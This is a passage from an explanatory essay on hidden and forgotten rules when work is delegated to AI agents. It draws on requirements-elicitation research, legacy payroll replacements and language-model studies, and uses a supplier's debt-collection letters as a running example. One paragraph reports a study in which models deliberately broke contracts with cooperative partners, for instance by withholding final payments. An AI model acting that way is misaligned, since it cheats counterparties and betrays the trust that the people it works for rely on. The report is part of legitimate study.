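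The theorem fits an open-ended goal such as "increase collections" better than a finite errand such as posting 400 letters. It also assumes that nobody revises the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a principal can keep gaining if she regularly resets the proxy to whatever matters most at the margin, as long as the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often she reviews it. In the small case, she would ask for cash until (5, 5) and then stop. They also consider an agent that leaves omitted quantities unchanged, an idea behind penalties on side effects. But the principal in their model knows everything she values and only lacks a way to list it all for the agent, whereas an office manager who has never noticed how much the firm depends on goodwill wouldn't know when to stop.

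### When one breach is the whole harm

Goodwill is an *omitted value* because the supplier wants as much as possible but will give up some for enough cash. The lawyers' hold on the caterer's account is an *omitted prohibition*. The agent may not send that letter, however much extra cash it collects from other customers, and one letter may do all the damage, for instance by giving the caterer's lawyers a threat to show a judge.

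The theorem doesn't cover this case well, because it assumes that true value changes smoothly. A prohibition is closer to a cliff. One could write the true value as

√x + √y − D·b,

where b is 0 until the agent breaks the rule and 1 afterwards, and D is the damage. Nothing gets gradually worse before the breach, so a principal who watches for falling value sees nothing until the harm is done. A trial run is weak evidence too. If the agent began with 20 letters picked at random from the 400, it would miss the caterer 95% of the time.

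Prohibitions are easier than values in one respect, because an agent can often obey them and still achieve most of its goal. It can leave out all twelve exceptions and still send 97% of the letters, without working out how much the lawyers' case is worth. To protect goodwill, it would have to judge how much annoyance each payment justifies.

A rule's wording doesn't show whether it is a prohibition or something to weigh against cash. "Never chase a balance under one dollar" sounds like a prohibition, but the old billing program probably skipped the hotel's 40 cents because a letter costs more than that, and breaking the rule once only wastes a stamp. "Be considerate to customers" sounds like something to weigh, but a single final notice to the dead baker's family could do lasting damage. The difference depends on how the harm grows with each breach, which an agent often can't learn from the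 rule alone.

### What agents have in place of a career

The comparison with employees is weakest where it depends on punishment. *Agent Contracts* (2026), which proposes formal limits on what AI agents may spend and do, notes that developers typically create a language-model agent for one task and then discard it, so punishing the agent would have no effect. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes making continued existence part of the contract for long-lived personal agents, but adds that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. The company that sells the agent can still lose customers and its reputation, which gives it a reason to train out common failures but little reason to learn details as specific as one supplier's caterer.

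Punishment may also matter less for AI. Economists worry about an employee's incentives because she has her own interests. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that an AI system has no inherent values, only the objective people give it, so conflict arises because nobody can specify that objective completely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield agree that designer and machine share a goal in principle, but point out that once the stated reward differs from what people want, the two are in effect working against each other.

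Unlike the box-carrying robot, current language models learn general norms from text, and they hardly need to be told that people don't like broken vases. The 2018 argument is dated in that respect. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also thought the right action would depend on the setting. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients consider it sacred. Stanczak and colleagues make a similar point about a model that suggests an evening at a bar in a place that prohibits alcohol. An employee learns her office's customs by working there, but the model has mostly learned what is usual elsewhere.

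An agent can also break a norm it knows. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol play customer or supplier in simulated catering contracts and told them only to maximize their own utility. The models broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of games. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. When the researchers told the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

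Macaulay's businessmen took it for granted that one honors a deal, and the models had certainly met that norm in their training text. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning found that 93.6% of the customers' breaches were largely deliberate, so ignorance doesn't explain them. The bare instruction to maximize probably led the models to treat the norm as not applying. Few employers would write such an instruction, but "collect as much as you can" is close to it. Merely telling a model about future dealings changed what it did, which qualifies the claim that sanctions can't work on agents.

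### Does inferring intent solve the problem?

An agent could treat the instruction as evidence of what the principal wants, rather than as the whole goal. The office manager presumably wants to stay in business, so the agent would not threaten the firm's own branch. This closes many gaps, but if the agent has no evidence of a rule, that rule will be missing from its estimate of what she wants, just as it was missing from the instruction.

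An agent can also infer rules that nobody holds. It might reason that the supplier values its customers, and so spare 30 slow payers who only ever pay after a threat. The manager can reread her instruction to see what she left out, but the agent's guesses aren't written down for her to check. Economists count the cost of monitoring an agent among the *agency costs* of delegation, a term that *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies to AI. The manager writes less when the agent infers rules, but she may have to spend part of the time she saves on checking them.

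Missing rules also affect who decides. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. The supplier keeps formal authority over every case its instructions omit, but an agent that fills the gaps by inference and posts 400 letters in a morning has real authority unless somebody checks the list first.

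An agent that knew exactly what the manager wanted would still send the letter in the caterer example, because the manager wants it sent and doesn't know about the lawyers' hold. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat learning what a community will condemn as a separate research problem from learning what one person prefers. An office needs a similar separation because some of its rules come from people who never speak to the agent.

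## How do analysts get people to state what they take for granted?

Requirements engineers have probably worked on unstated rules for longer than anyone else in computing, and they still find them hard. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (Palomares, Franch and colleagues, 2021) cites surveys in Austria and Brazil in which practitioners mentioned incomplete or hidden requirements among their most frequent problems. The person who elicits requirements is usually called an analyst. At the supplier, that could be a consultant, the office manager or the agent itself.

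### Known and unknown knowns

Gervasi and colleagues describe any piece of knowledge by four properties. It is *expressible* if the person who has it could put it into words, and *articulated* if they have done so. It is *accessible* to anyone who can use it in reasoning or acting, and *relevant* if it matters to the project. The credit controller's sense of the café is accessible to her, since she acts on it, but she can't express it. Somebody has articulated the pub's insolvency in the customer database, but it isn't accessible to an agent without a login. Nobody knows whether the school canteen's exemption is still relevant.

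Sutcliffe and Sawyer's *Requirements Elicitation* (2013) compares techniques using a framework with four classes. A *known known* is something the customer has told the analyst. A *known unknown* is something the analyst has not heard but suspects the customer could tell her. An *unknown known* is something the customer knows but the analyst does not suspect exists. An *unknown unknown* is something neither of them is aware of. Ferrari and colleagues give the example of an interview about a smart elevator in which neither side thought of safety certification.

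The table places the twelve customers for an analyst who knows debt collection in general but has never worked at this supplier.

| Customers | Can anybody express the rule? | Has anybody articulated it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café | No | No | Unknown known |
| Oldest customer, second branch | Yes | Not to outsiders | Unknown known |
| Restaurant group | Yes, in two halves | Only when making the deal | Unknown known |
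| Bar | Yes, but the salesman won't | Only to the bar | Unknown known |
| Caterer | Yes, in confidence | Among the lawyers | Known unknown |
| Baker, hospital, bistro, pub | Yes | Yes, in writing | Known unknown |
| School canteen, hotel | Not from memory | In the old program | Unknown unknown |

A rule's class depends partly on the analyst. Anyone who has collected debts will ask about disputes, deaths, returned goods, installments and insolvency. A newcomer might not, and for her the pub would be an unknown known. For known unknowns, the analyst only has to ask the right person directly, so most of the difficulty lies in the other two classes.

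### Asking people

Goguen and Linde (1993), in *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation*, argue that people's accounts of their own work are unreliable. Most people can tie their shoelaces but describe it very badly, because they learned it by watching and never have to explain it. Social scientists call the gap between what people say they do and what they actually do the "say-do problem". Goguen and Linde therefore advise analysts not to "ask people to describe activities that they do not normally describe", or at least not to believe the answers.

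Another weakness of questionnaires is that whoever writes the questions also chooses the categories. In one survey that Goguen and Linde quote, an interviewer asked a man whether he thought of himself as a Republican, a Democrat or an Independent. He said he thought of himself as a Christian, and then that he was a Jehovah's Witness. In ordinary conversation his answer would have started an interesting exchange, but survey interviewers may not depart from the script. If the supplier sent out a form asking which customers have special terms, the salesman might leave out the restaurant group because he thinks of the handshake as a favor.

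Open-ended interviews avoid this, and Sutcliffe and Sawyer list open-ended questions as the way to reach unknown knowns in interviews. Such questions could well bring out the owner's phone calls to her oldest customer. They are unlikely to bring out the café, because the controller can't explain it, or the bar, because the salesman is unwilling to.

Ferrari and colleagues found that an analyst can learn more from an interview by following up on misunderstandings. They simulated 34 interviews in which 11 experts from fields such as health care and 7 software engineers played customers with an idea for a new system. One analyst conducted all the interviews, and the researchers collected 232 remarks he had found ambiguous. In one interview, an art historian wanted software to help attribute paintings. The analyst asked whether the pictures were JPEG or TIFF files and learned that there was no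 digital archive. The historian had known this but hadn't thought it mattered.

According to Ferrari and colleagues, an analyst can learn what a customer has left partly unsaid when the customer makes a related remark that doesn't fit what the analyst already believes, and the analyst asks about it. Sometimes the analyst also learns that a stated rule is wrong. For example, a mechanical engineer said that a regulation required him to seek offers from every seller of a component. The analyst thought this was impossible and asked about it, and found that the engineer didn't know what the regulation required.

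The researchers counted 84% of the ambiguities with domain experts as leading to tacit knowledge and another 12% as leading to something neither side had known. With software engineers, the figures were 75% and 16%. These numbers are suggestive at best, because the researchers built their categories from the same remarks they classified, and they warn against generalizing. They also didn't check how much tacit knowledge came out of remarks that seemed clear.

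The technique fails when the analyst settles on a wrong meaning without noticing. This accounted for 7% of the ambiguities with domain experts, but that figure includes only mistakes that were discovered later. An agent that reads "every customer" as all 400 accounts makes the same kind of mistake.

### Showing, recalling and comparing

People often notice when something breaks a rule they would never have thought to state. Analysts use this by showing people a *scenario*, a concrete story about the system in use, or a *prototype*, an early version they can try. Goguen and Linde describe workers who wanted a place to work together and agreed to an extension to a long tabletop. Once builders installed it, its angle made it harder for the workers to look at documents together.

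The obvious prototype for the supplier's letters is a draft list of the 400 names, from which staff could strike accounts without giving a reason. Sutcliffe and Sawyer see only limited potential in prototypes for finding unknown knowns, and they think that what scenarios reveal depends partly on luck. That seems fair when the examples are a small sample of what the system will face. This list contains every account the first run will touch, so it should work better, provided the right people read it, including the lawyers.

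In a *think-aloud protocol*, a person talks through her thoughts while she works. Goguen and Linde distrust the method because people design what they say for a listener. In a well-known recording they analyze, a student solving a logic problem switches between "we," "I" and "you" and at one point says "excuse me." They also argue that the method must be flawed because the theory of problem solving it supported turned out to be wrong. That argument is weaker, since people can build a bad theory on good data. A controller who thought aloud about the café might still give respectable reasons that weren't her real ones, but the analyst would at least see which records she opens. Easterbrook (2004) warns interviewers about the same kind of after-the-fact rationalization in a set of teaching slides.

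In a *critical-incident interview*, the interviewer takes an expert back through an unusual event and asks what she noticed, how she read the situation and why she acted as she did. This suits exceptions, because people tell stories about trouble more readily than they recite rules, as Orr's copier technicians did. An interviewer who says "Tell me about a final notice you regretted" could learn of a handshake deal that the expert would not mention if asked "What are your rules?" But the second branch would not come up if nobody has ever threatened it by mistake.

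The *repertory grid*, which the psychologist George Kelly published in 1955, is more useful for judgments that people can't explain. The analyst presents three items and asks how two of them are alike but differ from the third. Shown three late cafés, the controller might say that two always pick up the phone and the third lets it ring. This answer gives the analyst a scale, from responsive to silent, that the controller may never have put into words before. More sets of three give more scales. Developers of expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge as written rules, later used the method to draw out such judgments. The scales are only candidates, and the analyst still has to check whether the controller's decisions follow them.

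### Watching people work

The ship-certification company DNV was replacing the software that its roughly 1,000 surveyors use to inspect ships. Before researchers began observing the surveyors, the developers had held a three-day workshop with 50 of them, followed by user tests every two or three months. For *Knowns and Unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people, mostly developers and surveyors, and shadowed seven surveyors at work. In more than 80 hours of observation, the researchers crawled through storage tanks and climbed crane towers with the surveyors.

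Observing the surveyors on board revealed things that the workshop and the tests had missed. Surveyors recorded defects during short, unpredictable breaks, such as while they waited for the crew to measure gas in a tank. Using the application took too many taps for these breaks, so they took photographs or wrote notes by hand. DNV had added a chat function to capture how surveyors solve problems, but the surveyors used it only for simple matters and telephoned one another about the hard ones. In interviews, they had simplified and generalized their work, as Goguen and Linde would expect, but on board they could point to what was happening and explain it in detail.

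Observation revealed less about intuition. Minutes after boarding one ship, a surveyor decided to check all the lights certified for explosive environments, and he went on to find numerous other faults. He attributed the decision to experience and a "gut feeling." The researchers identified some of the clues that surveyors respond to, such as fresh paint, a tidy deck and a tense crew. Developers can see from these clues that a rigid checklist is inadequate, but the clues alone wouldn't enable someone else to make the same choice.

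This is one company's experience, with no comparison group, and DNV paid for part of the research. It shows that a few days of observation can add a lot to what workshops find, but it doesn't show how much the observers missed. An observer at the supplier would probably see the controller pass over the café, but she would learn about the caterer only if the case came up that week. People also behave differently when watched, and the salesman would be very unlikely to grant unauthorized credit in front of her.

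### Comparing the techniques

Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006) reviewed the empirical studies in *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* and concluded that interviews, preferably structured ones, appeared to be among the most effective. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse, and the analyst's experience did not seem to matter. The reviewers call these findings preliminary because hardly anyone had replicated the studies.

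*Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (Dieste and Juristo, 2011) is a larger review that covers much the same ground. Dieste and Juristo found 564 publications and could use 26 of them, which reported 30 studies of 43 techniques. Their 17 conclusions are all about interviewing, sorting, think-aloud protocols and laddering (questioning that works up or down a chain of reasons), and none is about observation. The experiments therefore mostly compare ways of getting people to talk, and don't settle whether watching them works better.

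In *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and colleagues ran 12 quasi-experiments with 124 subjects and counted the concepts, rules and processes that each analyst correctly elicited. This count gives a rule any employee would mention the same weight as one nobody would think of, so a structured interview could score well and still miss the second branch.

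Palomares and colleagues interviewed 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish IT companies and found that group techniques such as meetings and workshops were the most popular, except in small projects. Most practitioners combined several techniques. Technical staff took part more often than business staff, although business staff are the ones who would know about something like a handshake deal. Sutcliffe and Sawyer see only limited potential in workshops for uncovering unknown knowns, and Goguen and Linde say that people of lower rank may not feel free to speak.

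### From an incident to a rule

Interviews and observation produce stories, which somebody then has to turn into rules that an agent can apply. Li and Zhao propose a method for this, O-I-B-A-R, named after its five stages: OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION and RESULT. The analyst pairs a case where a rule worked with a similar case where it failed, and looks for the variable that changed. For the café, with two invented incidents from the supplier's past, it would go like this:

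1. **OPEN** states a judgment that could fail, and where it applies. "A café more than 60 days late should get a final notice."
2. **IS** records when the judgment holds. A café that had stopped answering the phone got the notice and paid within a week.
3. **BUT** records a real failure. Another café, just as late and owing about as much, had called to promise a payment date. It got the notice, paid two days later and never ordered again.
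4. The analyst compares the two. The variable is whether the customer is still in touch. If several things had changed at once, she would split the incident into separate pairs.
5. She turns the variable into a question that somebody must answer for each new case, which Li and Zhao call a *suspension*. "Has this café been in touch since its last reminder?" The agent can check the call log, and ask the controller if the log is blank.
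6. **ACTION** and **RESULT** test the answer. The outcome may confirm the rule, move a threshold (in touch within two weeks, say, not four) or reveal a new variable, such as a talkative café that was about to close.

The BUT has to describe a real incident. "A café that is less than 60 days late should not get a notice" only restates the rule, so it can't reveal a variable the rule left out. Done properly, the exercise replaces the instruction "use your judgment with cafés" with a question people can answer.

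The answer may still be wrong. Two cafés differ in many ways, and Li and Zhao rely on human judgment to decide which difference mattered. The controller could be mistaken about her own reasons, like the subjects in Polanyi's example who named the wrong syllables. The supplier should test the variable on old accounts before an agent relies on it.

Li and Zhao report no evidence that the method improves decisions. Their short program illustrates a logical point: a rule that records only where it holds doesn't show whether a case needs a different action or a question. They also list five hypotheses and suggest comparing ordinary rules with O-I-B-A-R rules on real incidents that the rule writers haven't seen. Critical-incident interviews and repertory grids have a longer record, but that doesn't show this combination works.

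Their guidance on when to stop looking is more exact. Suppose T accounts in a row reveal no new variable. If the accounts are independent and the mix of customers stays the same, then with confidence 1 − δ the chance p that the next account reveals one satisfies

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/T).

After 60 uneventful accounts, the supplier could be 95% confident only that p is below 4.9%. It would need about 300 to lower that bound to 1%. The bound also fails if staff stop reporting bad outcomes, since the supplier couldn't tell that apart from there being none.

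### Language models as interviewers

Interviews take skilled people a lot of time, so researchers have tried giving some or all of the work to language models. In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025) chose 20 points at which a human interviewer had asked a follow-up question and had GPT-4o write one at each point from the preceding conversation. Raters found the model's questions no worse than the human ones in relevance, clarity and informativeness. When the researchers told both the model and human analysts to avoid a particular common mistake, the model's questions scored higher. But nobody asked interviewees the model's questions, so the ratings don't show what interviewees would have revealed.

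*LLMREI* (2025) tested a model that conducts the whole interview. The model performed about as well as human interviewers, and the more detailed of its two prompts reduced common interviewing errors. But it did not consistently elicit every requirement, and the study still recommends involving humans when requirements are complex or domain-specific, as most of the supplier's twelve exceptions are. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) cites earlier research that found that models left to chat freely often fail to uncover implicit requirements systematically and ask generic questions early on.

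In a third arrangement, a human conducts the interview with help from an AI assistant. Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026), in *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, compared 21 untrained interviewers who had AI help with 22 who had an hour's class and two training videos but no AI. The software wrote the script, tracked which topics had come up and offered follow-up questions on request.

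| Measure | Untrained, with AI | Trained, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Script quality, out of 100 | 92.8 | 74.8 |
| Topics covered | 9.6 | 14.5 |
| Scripted questions covered | 86% | 69% |
| Follow-up questions per topic | 3.43 | 1.15 |
| Share of elicited goals at the most detailed level | 0.653 | 0.598 |

The study's design can't separate the effect of the software from that of the training. More follow-up questions may help uncover unstated rules by giving the interviewer more chances to notice that something doesn't fit, but a rule stays unstated if nobody raises its topic. The software also built its scripts from the topics each interviewer knew best and dropped any she marked as unfamiliar, which is risky when the aim is to find out what she doesn't know. The participants were students discussing consumer apps, so the study did not test rules inside an organization.

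Two other studies come closer to that problem. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) had an agent question the employees of simulated companies to reconstruct a data table's description. The agent recovered 94.9% of the information, often without reaching the employee who was its source. That is encouraging for the restaurant group, where two people each know half the rule. But the simulated employees' knowledge was already in words, so the test is weak evidence about the café. The researchers were preparing to try the agent on real employees at a company called Kunumi.

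Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, had a model read interview transcripts and infer requirements that nobody had stated. Domain experts thought that 75% of these requirements offered useful automation or could save time. But an expert may welcome a suggestion even if nobody in the organization currently follows it. If a model inferred "send no final notice in December" from the supplier's interviews, the idea would be sensible, but somebody would still have to say whether it is the firm's rule.

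Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o or the GPT-5 mini that Singhal and colleagues used, and they probably word their questions better. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) scores models automatically over a whole interview, which should make progress easier to measure. None of these studies started from a full list of a real organization's unstated rules, so they don't show what share of those rules a model interviewer misses. A model could question everyone at the supplier in a morning, but the salesman would probably be even less willing to tell it about the bar, because the model keeps a transcript.

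## What do replacements of old computer systems show about forgotten rules?

Interviews can't recover a rule everybody has forgotten. Nobody at the supplier could have told an interviewer why the school canteen gets no letters, or that the office ignores balances of 40 cents, because only the old billing program still applied those exceptions. Organizations often discover such rules when they replace an old system, and governments have investigated some replacements that went badly.

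### How a program becomes the only record

A rule usually enters a program as a small change. Somebody in accounts asks for an exception and a programmer adds a condition. The program then applies the exception, so nobody has to remember it, and eventually both people leave. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how changes made without the original developers can obscure what those developers intended. The researchers studied COBOL, a business programming language from 1959 that banks and governments still rely on. Two of them checked 2,316 functions (named blocks of code) from 14 open-source projects for comments that correctly explained them, and kept 243.

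Replacing an old system can remove a forgotten rule without causing an error message. In *AgentModernize*, Ahmed and Galib (2026) recall a telephone company's software for setting up customers' services. A translation into a modern language compiled correctly but dropped an exemption for suspended accounts that the old program had applied for 15 years.

Other rules were never in the code. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever its makers promised. Suppose the supplier's old program lists late accounts by customer number because it stores them that way. The hotels happen to have the highest numbers, so the bookkeeper, who knows the hotels, takes the last page and leaves the rest to her assistant. A new program that sorts the list by amount could send hotels to the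 assistant. Nobody could have foreseen this by reading the code, because the rule that the bookkeeper handles hotels existed only in how the office used the printout.

The usual advice for such cases is Chesterton's fence. In a 1929 book, the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who wants to remove a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. Chesterton would let him remove it only once he could say what it was for. This guards against assuming that a fence has no purpose because the reformer can't see one. Applied strictly, though, the rule would stop the supplier from ever chasing the canteen for payment, since the only person who knew the reason may be dead. It is more workable to search harder for the reason when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo.

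### Two payroll failures

Payroll is a harsh test of a replacement system because thousands of people check the result every two weeks. The health department of Queensland, Australia, replaced a payroll system called LATTICE, and Canada's federal government replaced a 40-year-old system with one called Phoenix. IBM was the main contractor for both replacements. *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (Chesterman, 2013) reports the findings of an inquiry led by a retired judge. The Auditor General of Canada audited Phoenix in *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) and *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). The Queensland staff number below comes from *Evidence of Testing* (Ross, 2013), a software-testing firm's blog post.

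| | Queensland Health | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| People paid | About 78,000 | 290,000 |
| Pay rules | 221 groups of awards (binding pay terms) | More than 80,000 rules, reflecting over 105 collective agreements and other contracts |
| Went live | March 14, 2010 | February 24 and April 21, 2016 |
| Original price or budget | A$98 million, including work for other departments | C$310 million, including C$155 million for the software |
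| Later cost or errors | An estimated A$1.2 billion over eight years | Over C$520 million in outstanding pay errors by June 2017 |

The two counts of pay rules use different units, so they don't show that Canada's payroll was hundreds of times more complicated.

Queensland was in a hurry because LATTICE's supplier had said it would stop servicing the system after June 2008. The contract, signed on December 5, 2007, required the new payroll by July 31, 2008. IBM had about two weeks, later extended by two more, to establish what the system had to do. According to Chesterman, perhaps the best method would have been "sitting down with a payroll clerk at the computer" to see how the job was done. Nobody did this, apparently because it would have taken too long, and an IBM employee assumed that the department already had the information. The department, which Chesterman calls "passive, perhaps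 lazy," never told IBM everything a working payroll needed. IBM later argued that "payroll is payroll," but it had started from the housing department's payroll, which covered only a few awards and no rosters.

These mistakes left rules out of the new system, but people had not forgotten the rules. Clerks were still running the payroll every two weeks, and some state employees knew LATTICE well enough to keep it going at a basic level. The builders could have learned a great deal by watching the clerks and questioning these employees.

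Poor governance explains why the system went live anyway. The requirements were never settled, and the contract did not give the state the final say on them. When the project missed its checkpoints, the two sides changed or ignored the criteria. After ten abandoned attempts, the system went live and failed to pay staff accurately. The payroll took many months to get working, and even then about 1,000 people were needed to process the data for each pay run. Better governance would not have supplied the missing rules, but it could have delayed the launch instead of letting wages go unpaid.

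The effect of losing experienced staff is easier to see in Canada, because many left before the new software arrived. The old system relied on pay advisors, who did many steps by hand and corrected errors. By early 2016 the government had eliminated about 1,200 advisor positions in 46 departments and replaced them with 460 at a new center in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Many of the old advisors did not move there. In July 2015, while the old software was still in use, each advisor in Miramichi could handle about 150 employees' files, down from 184 before the move. The Auditor General of Canada attributed the drop largely to a lack of training and experience.

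The center's backlog grew from about 42,000 pay requests in January 2015 to 96,000 a year later, partly because departments were still transferring their files. After Phoenix launched, the backlog rose to 494,500 by June 2017. The Auditor General of Canada calculated that about half of employees had an error in one of their paychecks in April 2017.

Most of what the auditors say Phoenix lacked had been left out on purpose. In 2012 IBM said the system would cost C$274 million to build and implement, far above the approved C$155 million. The executives in charge removed or deferred more than 100 functions rather than ask for more money. One of these functions was the processing of requests for retroactive pay. The auditors later checked 111 of the 984 functions planned for the launch and found 30 missing. A fifth of the others had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them.

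The executives also canceled a pilot with one department because Phoenix still had major defects and rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch. A consultant recommended running the old system in parallel, but the executives did not consider the advice before going live. In a message to Parliament, the Auditor General of Canada (2018) said that only fundamental failures of management and oversight could explain why nobody had stopped the project.

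Some weaknesses became apparent only after departments started using Phoenix. These are the most likely cases of rules the builders never knew about, because the builders had not drawn on the departments' experience with complex pay requests or let them review a full list of functions. Neither audit reports how many such cases there were. Both payroll failures are therefore weaker evidence about forgotten rules than about what happens when an organization fails to consult the people who know the rules, or lets those people go before the replacement works.

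### A replacement that went well

In 2015 GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, replaced the code that merges two sets of changes to the same files. This was a much smaller job than replacing a payroll system, but many people relied on the result. At first, users still got the old code's results, while the new code also ran on a share of the same live requests and a tool compared the two outputs. The engineers investigated the differences before they switched to the new code.

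One difference came from a bug in the old code. It reported the number of conflicts between two sets of changes in a field that went back to zero at 256, so a merge with 256 conflicts looked like a merge with none. If the engineers had copied the old behavior exactly, they would have copied the bug.

Unlike the teams in Queensland and Canada, GitHub's engineers compared the new system with the old one on real cases and set out to explain any mismatch before launch. They also had an easier job, because computing a merge twice doesn't harm anyone. An employer could test a payroll system the same way, by calculating everyone's pay twice and paying it once. Replacing a large system is still expensive. Lei and colleagues mention a migration at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that took five years and cost $749.9 million.

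### Ways to recover a rule

Reading the old code can uncover conditions that almost never apply, but it is slow, and part of a rule may be in a settings file or in the way the language stores numbers. COBOL normally cuts off decimals that don't fit into a field. A late fee of 1.5% on $35.90 comes to 53.85 cents, which a COBOL program may store as 53. A new program that rounds would charge 54 cents, and a programmer reading the old code would find no instruction about rounding.

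A *characterization test*, as the programmer Michael Feathers named it, records what a program does now, whether or not that is correct. For example, a tester gives the old billing program a 40-cent invoice that is 61 days late, sees that it produces no letter, and records "no letter" as the expected result. The new program must then produce the same result. These tests are good at catching accidental changes, but only for inputs that somebody thought to try. A tester who makes up customers would probably miss any rule that applies only to the canteen's customer code.

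The supplier can avoid that problem by running the old program and the agent in parallel on the real ledger. Suppose the old program skips only the canteen and the hotel. It would list 398 accounts and the agent would list 400, so the supplier could find the two forgotten rules by checking the differences. The other ten exceptions would not show up, because the old program listed those customers too and staff removed them by hand. To find those, the supplier would have to compare the agent's list with the 388 letters that staff would post. Canada's old pay system also relied on advisors to complete the program's work. If the government had compared Phoenix only with the old software, it could have missed whatever the advisors did afterwards.

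Timing matters as well. A comparison that runs from April to June can't test a rule that applies only at Christmas.

People who maintained the old program may remember why it does something odd. An interviewer will probably learn more by showing them the line of code than by asking what the rules are, but she has to reach them before they retire.

### Rule, workaround or bug?

All this may still leave the supplier unsure what to do about the canteen. The line of code that skips it may be a rule, written because the school agreed long ago to settle its bills once a year. It may be a workaround for an office printer, since thrown out, that used to jam on the school's long address. Or it may be a bug, left by a programmer who used the canteen's code in a test and forgot to delete the line.

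The line and the program's output are the same in all three cases, so the supplier cannot tell the cases apart with a characterization test or a parallel run. They need evidence from outside the program's logic, such as a note by the programmer, a letter in the school's file or a phone call to the school.

Even if the line turns out to be a bug, the school has gone years without a final notice and may have come to rely on paying late, as Hyrum's law would suggest. The supplier can correct the program, but it would be wise to warn the school first.

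### What language models can recover

Language models can now do much of the reading of old code. Ahmed and Galib wrote eight imitation legacy programs for telephone companies and a bank, each roughly 200 to 300 lines long. The programs contained 106 rules, 42 of them implicit, meaning a reader had to infer them from things like default values and error handling. A group of agents extracted the rules, wrote them into a specification, generated a new program from it and tested the result. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the specification captured 92.3% of the rules, but the new programs passed only 23.0% of the tests. In a scenario about billing disputes, the agents tried to repair the program but fixed two rules and broke seven others.

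So a model can find a rule and still fail to keep it in the new program. But the 23.0% is probably a poor measure of what current models can do. GPT-5.3-codex, a far more capable model, scored only 7.8% with the same method and 16.0% when given only the old program and one instruction. With that instruction it passed every test in one scenario, so it must have failed nearly all the tests in the rest. This suggests that whole programs failed to run or to connect their parts, not just that the models lost individual rules. The 92.3% may also be unreliable, because the programs were short and one researcher both drew up the list of rules and judged which the models had found.

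Models do better at translating small programs. In *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on COBOL, and it translated up to 83.9% of test programs into Java correctly at the first attempt. But the test programs came from short programming exercises with known right answers, whereas nobody knows the right answer when a rule has been forgotten.

Some of the best industrial evidence is about summaries of old code, which engineers read before they change anything. *CoSTAR* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 business-critical sections of COBOL from real company systems that were being modernized. Three engineers, each with more than ten years of COBOL experience, rated summaries from two models without knowing which model had written each one. One was a small model trained to take account of data definitions, such as how many decimals a field can hold, which COBOL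 keeps apart from the program's logic. It scored 3.08 out of 4 for completeness, while a much larger model that the company already used scored 2.85. A 3 meant that the summary covered the main behavior and most of the essential information, so an engineer who relied on such a summary could easily miss a rare exception.

*Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to decide which code summaries an expert should check. The IT company Infosys has put the approach into use. In the reported test, each summary's score combined the model's confidence in its own wording with another model's rating of how much of the code the summary covered. Of 30 summaries of a demonstration credit-card system, 8 left out error handling, edge cases or validation rules, which is where one would expect to find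 exceptions.

Experts accepted 16 of the 17 high-scoring summaries and none of the 3 low-scoring ones. That is promising, but the paper describes a sample of 100 pieces of code and its results table covers only 30. The method also can't detect a mistake that all the models share.

Lin and colleagues report that the US Department of Government Efficiency planned in 2025 to use AI to move more than 60 million lines of COBOL at the Social Security Administration within months, but gave up after nearly a year. They don't say what went wrong, so the case doesn't show whether missing rules played a part.

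None of these tests required a model to distinguish a rule from a workaround or a bug. A more capable model should be better at searching old emails and change logs for the reason behind a line of code. If nobody wrote the reason down, the model will have to ask someone or leave the question open.

### Agents that change live systems

An agent that works in a live system often replaces or removes small parts of it. It may tidy a customer table, delete a field that looks unused or rewrite a script that runs every night. Any of these changes can remove a forgotten rule, and they are less likely than a new payroll system to get a test plan or a pilot.

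The agent can apply a practical version of Chesterton's fence. Before it deletes a field, it can look for programs that read the field and people who use reports based on it. If it finds none, it can disable the field but keep the data until the year-end accounts are finished, in case an annual process needs it. Working in the codebase and releasing changes in stages may reveal further dependencies.

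Parallel running also works for AI agents if they can prepare decisions without acting on them. The supplier's agent can draw up its list of 400 customers while staff make their own as usual, and the supplier can compare the two before mailing anything. This comparison is possible only while staff still do the job, so a firm that lets its credit controller go on the day the agent starts repeats one of Canada's mistakes.

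Agents can also create new forgotten rules, much faster than the programmers who patched the old billing program did. If an agent adds a condition that skips one customer and doesn't record why, the next agent will find another unexplained exception. It takes an agent almost no effort to record the reason, who asked for the exception and when somebody should review it.

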